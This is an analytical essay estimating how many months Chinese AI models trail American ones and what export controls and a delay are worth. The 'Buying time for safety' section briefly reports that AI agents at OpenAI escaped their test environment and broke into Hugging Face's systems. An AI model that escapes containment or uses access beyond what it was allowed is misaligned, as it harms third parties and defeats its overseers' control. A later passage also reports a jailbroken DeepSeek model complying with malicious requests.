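Moonshot's Kimi K3 had equally mixed results. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and the newer Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. The Decoder reports that it also ranked first among models for how well people liked their web page code. But it solved about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest tier of a mathematics test from Epoch AI, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that Moonshot conceded "a noticeable gap in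 user experience".

Distillation could produce this uneven profile, because a student model learns best what its teacher's answers cover. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking results are consistent with American allegations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The results would also make sense if Moonshot cared more about web pages than about hacking.

CAISI's comparisons also leave out models that haven't been publicly released, including any stronger ones that American companies already use internally.

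Other features of the tests can make the gap look too large. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, and DeepSeek's model did worst in hacking, where it solved 32 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. On a test of expert-level science, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent, ahead of Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old. A comparison based only on science would have shown a much shorter lag.

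Limits on test length can lower the score of a model that needs many attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) stopped each simulated attack after the model had processed 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on only 41 tasks from one benchmark.

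Most comparisons also leave out price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them. A company with a fixed budget may therefore see a smaller gap than one that wants the best model at any price.

The non-public tests are the best evidence because developers can't prepare for them. They suggest a lag of roughly six to eight months in general ability during 2026.

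### Compute and everyday use

The gap looks much larger when measured by the computing power available to each side. Rhodium Group puts it at about 6-fold before the changes it expects in 2027. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power. It also cites the Institute for Progress, which expected that overseas computing power to equal about a million H100s at the end of 2026. Together, these estimates imply a Chinese total of about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

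China may not be behind in everyday use. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June. The figure includes people who tried a chatbot once, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, told the newspaper that the gap between the top models could last "for quite some time", but that China might do as well or better at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

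Armed forces keep most of their use of AI secret, and tests of a country's models are a poor guide to it. An army can lag because its data is disorganised or its officers distrust the software, even if its country has excellent models. It can also do a lot with a model that is eight months old.

### From compute to months

The earlier lag formula can convert the compute gap into months of model progress, but its growth factor must cover both the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. Researchers call this combination effective compute.

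CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites estimates from early 2025 that computing resources grow 4.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, which together increase effective compute 13.8-fold a year. Newer figures are higher. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, effective compute grows 50-fold. Ho's range for algorithms, from twofold to 50-fold, puts that growth anywhere from 10-fold to 250-fold.

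| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a 6-fold gap in available compute | Lag from a 26-fold gap in chip output |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (low end) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 13.8-fold (early 2025 estimate) | 8 months | 15 months |
| 50-fold (2026 best guess) | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 250-fold (high end) | 4 months | 7 months |

The 26-fold gap is Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in 2026. At all but the highest growth rate, it implies a longer lag than the tests show, mainly because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, rented or smuggled. The gap in available compute is a better guide to the lag, and the two middle rows give 5.5 to 8 months, close to the measured lag.

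These lags are much shorter than the two to four years that similar ratios implied for raw computing power. A Chinese developer with as much computing power today as an American developer had three years ago can get much more out of it by using today's algorithms.

The calculation matches the tests closely partly by luck, because it omits at least two factors with opposite effects on the lag. Computing power is more concentrated in the United States. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as smaller Chinese developers in 2025, and Epoch AI finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. A tenfold gap would mean a lag of 7 to 10.5 months at the two middle growth rates. But Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which shortens the lag.

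### Where the nine months comes from

In late November 2026, news reports warned that the lag could grow to nine months, a figure that appears to come from DeepSeek. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation.

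The estimate depended on American companies blocking distillation and had nothing to do with chips. That condition is easy to miss in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which came out a day later and gave the nine-month figure in a headline that listed export controls first and the distillation crackdown last. The starting gap of three to six months is also DeepSeek's own assessment, and in CAISI's April tests its best model was further behind.

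Moonshot warned that it would take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model is as close to the American frontier at release as before, a 12-month interval would increase Moonshot's average lag by about three months, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

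For Chinese developers as a whole, the first effect should be smaller. Losing their overseas computing power, 30 percent of the total, would add one to two months to their lag at the two middle growth rates. The loss would grow over time, since the Institute for Progress had expected the overseas part to nearly triple during 2027. If the gap in available compute doubles to 12-fold, as in Rhodium's strict scenario, the lag would grow by two to three months. DeepSeek could then be nearly a year behind if it also lost distillation completely.

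Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had planned to release its largest model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The News International reports that the distillation blocks had already slowed the model's development and that the new rule could delay its release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth over the coming year and a return to its previous pace in 2028. If Alibaba is right, the rule will cause a one-time delay rather than a lasting slowdown.

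### What the lag would be without the controls

The effect of the chip controls depends on how much more computing power Chinese companies would have had without them. If they would have had *k* times as much, the formula gives:

delay from the controls = ln(*k*) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

American companies now have 6 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If they would have had 4 times as much without the controls, *k* is 6/4, or 1.5. The last column uses the growth factors of 50 and 13.8.

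| Chinese compute without controls (US = 100) | *k* | Delay from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1–2 months |
| 33 | 2 | 2–3 months |
| 50 | 3 | 3–5 months |
| 100 | 6 | 5.5–8 months |

The last row, in which the controls explain the whole lag, is unlikely because American companies have much more money to spend. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. Smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax could hardly have matched Anthropic's spending even with free access to chips. The first row looks too low for the largest Chinese companies, which were ready to spend $16 billion on a single order of weakened chips in 2025.

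The timing of the rules also suggests that much of the lag has other causes. The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them to China. CSIS reports that the resulting A800 and H800 were so close to the originals that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling. The United States closed this loophole in October 2023. The controls can therefore explain little of the lag in 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy chips nearly as good as the best.

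After that, the gap in hacking skills narrowed between 2025 and 2026, even though the H800s were aging. Rented chips and distillation probably made up for some of the loss, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts also credit Chinese developers' efficiency. The controls may have encouraged that efficiency, which would make their net effect smaller than the table implies. But developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so discover fewer new methods, which would make the net effect larger.

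Comparing companies also gives mixed evidence. The same DeepSeek engineers who could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips succeeded with Nvidia's, so American chips clearly matter. But having the chips isn't enough to make a company a leading developer. In mid-2022, DeepSeek's parent company owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and CSIS notes that only four other Chinese companies had as many. All four were large technology companies, yet DeepSeek became the country's top AI laboratory.

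Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, provides a comparison because it faced no embargo and could buy whatever Nvidia sold. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 four months earlier. Medium 3 was a mid-sized model, so the comparison favors DeepSeek. Still, a developer with unrestricted access to American chips can fall behind for lack of money or customers.

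In 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, went further and sketched a deliberately extreme case in which the sanctions hurt but lifting them "would not change the big picture", because the main problem was weak Chinese demand for AI chips. That is hard to believe in late 2026. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

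The best Chinese models lag by about seven months, and the chip controls probably account for one to five months of that, with three as the best guess. Without the controls, those models would probably still be two to six months behind. This estimate covers the years up to the November 2026 rule, which has barely begun to take effect.

### Evidence that should change the estimate

ByteDance may offer the clearest test during 2027 of how much of the lag comes from chips and how much from distillation. It reportedly avoids distilling rival models, so the distillation crackdown should hardly affect it, but it does rent chips abroad. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. If ByteDance's models fall several months further behind, the estimated share of the lag that comes from chips should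 go up. If ByteDance keeps pace while Moonshot and Z.AI fall further behind, distillation probably mattered more.

The new rule also affects companies unequally. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they invested early in data centres at home, and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most. A growing performance gap between the two groups would be further evidence that chips matter. That evidence would be strongest if the gap appeared on non-public tests, where companies can't hide a shortage of computing power by tuning their models to the test.

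Two other developments would suggest that the controls have a smaller effect. One is a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei's chips. The other is a lag that stays at about seven months through 2027 even though the US government refuses most licences for rented computing.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose separating what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. They count smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and help from American models in the second group. If the second group is large, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so China would find it harder to catch up if American developers slowed down. Three American security agencies believe that it is. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI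 (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and asserts that it makes development "significantly shorter", but doesn't estimate by how many months.

### How forecasts about Chinese models turned out

Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people tended to underestimate Chinese models. Early in 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put China at least two years behind the United States in generative AI. A reporter for Fortune (2024) agreed after visiting a Shanghai AI conference that July. That estimate was too high even then, because the gap on Epoch AI's index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. CSIS judged R1 comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, naming Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released seven months before R1, and OpenAI's o1, released in preview four months before.

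After R1, many people made the opposite mistake. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models in Epoch AI's data scored about 145 and the best American one 154. American models had passed 145 in April, so the Chinese models were still about eight months behind. RAND's other prediction, that the American advantage in total computing power would last, has held up.

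Kimi K3 caused a similar reaction in July 2026. The day after the model's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Within a week of the Axios article, the British and American institutes published much less flattering results from their hacking tests. In October, DeepSeek's own researchers still thought they were three to six months behind.

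The newsletter TheWhiteBox reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the models a chance of 20 percent or less of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. It is too early to judge that forecast.

Someone who ignored the news and predicted at the start of each year that Chinese models would stay about seven months behind would have been more accurate than Tsai, RAND or Fedasiuk. That rule worked while Chinese developers could fairly easily rent American chips abroad and distil American models. Both became much harder in the autumn of 2026, so the rule is less reliable for 2027.

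## What a delay is worth

The chip controls have probably set Chinese AI models back by one to five months. Few analysts expect the controls to exclude China for good, so the main dispute is over how much a delay of months, or at most a year or two, is worth. At one extreme, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, strategic planners believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human mental work, will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". At the other extreme is the view that a few months hardly matter, because a country needs decades to put a new technology to full use.

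### How a temporary lead might become lasting

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for the first view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would have the technology to themselves, at least for a while. Amodei said it was possible, though not certain, that they could turn this temporary lead into "a durable advantage", since AI can help make smarter AI.

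He had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, better AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about that summer. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains that more chips give a company the computing power to run more experiments and find more efficient methods, a cycle that speeds up as AI systems take over the research. Anthropic thought that stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

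Faster research changes what a lag means. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and AI researchers then let it make five years of ordinary progress in seven months. The rival is still seven months behind by the calendar, but it now trails by five years of ordinary progress. If it can speed up just as much when it reaches the same point, the huge gap will soon close again. For the advantage to last, the leader must do something decisive in the meantime, or the rival must lack the means to speed up. The argument therefore needs four premises:

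- AI will soon make AI research much faster
- the speed-up depends on computing power that the rival lacks
- the leader can use its lead before the rival catches up
- the rival can't steal or copy the results

### Evidence on the four premises

Good evidence shows that AI already speeds up AI research, but there is less evidence that the effect will be enormous. Rhodium Group treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, since developers have used AI for years to write code and tune their chips. It judges that models can't yet build their successors without human help, though they may be getting close. Amodei can see his own company's research, which outsiders can't, but he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Epoch AI's data show a faster pace from April 2024, which is too early to be the change Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. Nobody yet knows whether AI researchers will improve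 faster than the remaining problems get harder.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) roughly estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China overall, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can't split every problem into parallel experiments, Parrack expects the 3.5-fold advantage to make research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the earlier formula for changing lags, a rival working at 1/1.9 of the leader's pace falls almost six months further behind each year. A seven-month lag would grow to about 18 months in two years, within the range Anthropic hopes for.

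The measured lag has not grown like that so far. Distillation and rented chips may have offset the gap in computing power, or the gap may have mattered less while people did most of the research.

CSIS adds that national totals can mislead, because China needs only enough chips for one developer to keep up. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, by pooling its resources. If current trends continue, a single model will need millions of chips by 2030, and pooling will no longer be enough. Amodei described a choice between a China with millions of chips and a China without them, but neither describes the situation in 2026 well. Chinese companies have the equivalent of a few million H100s, but these are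 spread over many companies, and some of them are abroad.

The third premise has the least support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but could not turn this into a lasting monopoly. In AI, the best example of a useful lead comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws on its own. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox web browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months was enough to repair a lot of software before attackers had a similar model, but it did nothing to stop China from building one.

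Military advantage is harder to gain from a model alone. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. Bauschard replies in *The Race to What?* (2026) that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and that China may be stronger in some of these. He suggests asking whether a specific capability can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the advantage will last beyond the next model release.

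The fourth premise is also doubtful. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy its methods overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study that found leading developers were not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but that won't stop a spy, and governments will take greater risks to steal a model they think could decide the balance of power.

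If each of the four premises had a 60 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, all four would hold about 13 percent of the time. The premises are actually connected, since very fast self-improvement, for example, would make computing power more important and theft more tempting. Still, the calculation shows that someone can think each premise is likely and the conclusion is unlikely. Whether a 13 percent chance justifies the controls depends on what is at stake and on the controls' downsides.

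### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues the opposite, but accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, were close and only the best American chips could produce it. A delay of a few years would then let American companies build it first and gain a permanent advantage. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had written in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that much of the policy depends on whether AI progress accelerates or levels off.

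Brookings argued that progress was levelling off, because larger models were bringing only modest gains and the leading ones had become hard to tell apart in practice. If so, the controls would help Chinese chipmakers at American companies' expense and gain little in return. It also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model that it said relied entirely on domestic chips.

This assessment of AI progress is out of date. The commentary appeared in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview and several months before the acceleration that Amodei describes. The Zhipu example is also weaker than it looked, because the November rule on rented chips may delay the company's next large model.

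The conditional argument is stronger, but it leaves out the number of AI systems a country can run. Parrack points out that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many to work in its economy or defend against cyberattacks. Chip controls therefore have some value each year they hold, whether or not superintelligence is near.

### Adoption against invention

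Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the strategic-assets formula with Allan Dafoe, doubts that being first matters so much. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly through wide adoption, which usually takes decades. The country that trains enough ordinary engineers to apply the technology in many industries tends to win, even if another country invented it.

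Ding's cases include the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry, the most celebrated science-based industry of the time, but American companies, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, and the United States became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

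On this view, a nine-month lag in the best model matters little if companies need 20 years to reorganise around AI. China's policy fits the theory. According to Brookings, its "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Anthropic ranks model quality first but accepts part of the argument, warning that China could shift the balance of power with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster.

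Ding also considers how separation harms the leader. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, an interview with Falci (2022), he said that American companies benefit from Chinese customers, partners and ideas, and that policymakers had accepted harm to their own companies in order to harm China more. If adoption decides the contest, policymakers also need to ask whether the controls slow China's use of AI, and by how much.

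The theory's main weakness is that its cases come from technologies that people had to install themselves. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can already rewrite the software it will work with. AI may therefore spread much faster through work done entirely on computers than through factories and hospitals. A nine-month delay could matter a great deal in hacking, where an attacker can use a new model immediately, and very little in manufacturing.

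### Buying time for safety

A delay could also give developers time to make AI safer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study the relevant failures in real systems. According to Bauschard, Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If so, each month that China is delayed gives American developers another month to work on safety.

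Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months and both normally advance at the same pace. If the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese catch up after 14 months. The Americans have made seven months of progress in that time, so they have gained seven months. If they slow to three quarters of their normal pace, the Chinese catch up after 28 months, when the Americans have made 21 months of progress, so the gain is again seven months. However the Americans spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind.

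Parrack thinks American developers can do better, because they have more chips. If equal effort would make American research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, a leading American developer could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. It could do so for as long as its advantage in chips lasted.

How much time safety requires is even less certain:

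- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, so they need hardly any lead.
- Amodei wants a year or two, which is more than the current lead.
- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could expect. He would pause AI research and seek an agreement with China, and would try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

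The newsletter article *America First* raises the possibility that slower American releases would slow China too, without a treaty, if Chinese developers mostly follow American models. It acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. The idea also conflicts with the crackdown on distillation, because the better American companies become at keeping Chinese developers away from their models, the less a slower American pace would hold China back.

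### Whether leaders would use the time

A developer can also use its lead to go faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, describes how governments give up safety rules in the hope of winning the AI race. He argues that this makes no sense because the resulting lead disappears within months, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of a lead, and Abiri is criticizing deregulation, which speeds up the leader, rather than export controls, which slow the rival. But a government can do both, and if it restricts chips to gain time and then drops its safety rules to gain speed, it wastes the time it gained.

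Competition among American companies may also use up the lead. Being a year ahead of China doesn't protect an American company from another that is a month behind it. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but notes that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

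The record so far is mixed. According to Parrack, OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release after safety failures, so a company will sometimes slow down once something has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but the proposal is an early outline for legislation.

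Anthropic argues that a close race would make everyone less careful, and that Chinese developers are already less careful than American ones. It cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test results are a reason to care who leads, but they don't show that American companies would take more care if their lead were longer.

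The attempt to gain time may also make cooperation harder. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Chinese researchers complained that he wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. The two aims are partly compatible, since the White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while the chip controls were in force. An agreement to slow down would require far more trust than a hotline.

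### The danger of a closing window

If a lead could become permanent, the rival would have a strong reason to act before it did. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. The danger grows with the value of the lead. A rival that expects never to catch up may prefer a dangerous gamble, which it wouldn't need if it expected to catch up in seven months.

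Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this logic in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that seeks sole control of superintelligence, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side should be deterred from racing ahead if it knows the other can wreck its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also support chip controls, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

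Critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Here a government would have to attack first, based on a guess about how close a secret project was to success. Such guesses might be poor, since the CSIS study predicts that the United States will learn of major Chinese advances one or two years after they happen. Sabotage might also fail to stop the project, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. And neither side has said which step would trigger an attack, so either could provoke one by accident.

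Judging by past nuclear programmes, a country may act to set back a rival's programme, but it won't always do so. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. Yet nobody bombed the Soviet or Chinese programmes, although American officials considered attacking China's. Governments have mostly used force against weaker countries that could not hit back hard. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so open attack is less likely and covert sabotage is the more plausible danger.

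Chip controls may also weaken one restraint on a war over Taiwan. A war would probably stop production at TSMC, and China has less to lose from that if it can't buy TSMC's best chips anyway.

### Nine months under two views

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a delay depends on these beliefs. Suppose the controls last five years, cost the leader $10 billion a year and put the rival nine months further behind. Nine months is probably longer than the delay the controls have caused so far. All dollar figures here are invented for illustration.

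Under the threshold view, only the chance of a lasting advantage matters. The leader would be four months ahead without the controls and is 13 months ahead with them. Nobody knows how long a lead it needs. If any length up to 36 months is equally likely, there is a 25 percent chance that the required lead is between four and 13 months, the only range in which the controls make the difference. Multiplying this by the 13 percent chance that all four premises hold gives about a 3 percent chance that the controls produce a lasting advantage. If the leader would pay $5 trillion for that advantage, the delay is worth about $160 billion.

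Under the slow-adoption view, suppose the rival's use of AI grows evenly over 20 years, until preventing it would be worth $100 billion a year to the leader. That value rises by $5 billion each year, so keeping the rival nine months behind is worth at most $3.75 billion a year. The total over the first five years is about $17 billion.

| | Threshold view | Slow-adoption view |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the nine months | About 3 percentage points more chance of a lasting advantage | The rival reaches each stage of adoption nine months later |
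| Value over five years | $160 billion | $17 billion |
| Cost over five years | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $110 billion | Loss of $33 billion |

Neither result is robust. If each of the four premises has a 40 percent chance instead of 60, the value under the threshold view falls to $32 billion, less than the cost. The gain would also disappear if the larger lead raised the chance of a war costing $10 trillion by 1.1 percentage points. The slow-adoption column counts only the delay in model quality. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies the rival can run, and that limit could be worth more than the nine-month delay.

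The two views also differ on timing. If adoption is slow, a nine-month delay is worth about the same whenever it comes, but if there is a threshold, the delay is valuable only if it is in effect when the leader crosses that threshold. In Rhodium's forecast, strict enforcement doubles the gap in computing power in 2027, but strong Chinese chip production could undo the gain by 2030. A government that expects the threshold within two years therefore has a much better case for strict controls than one that expects it in the 2030s.
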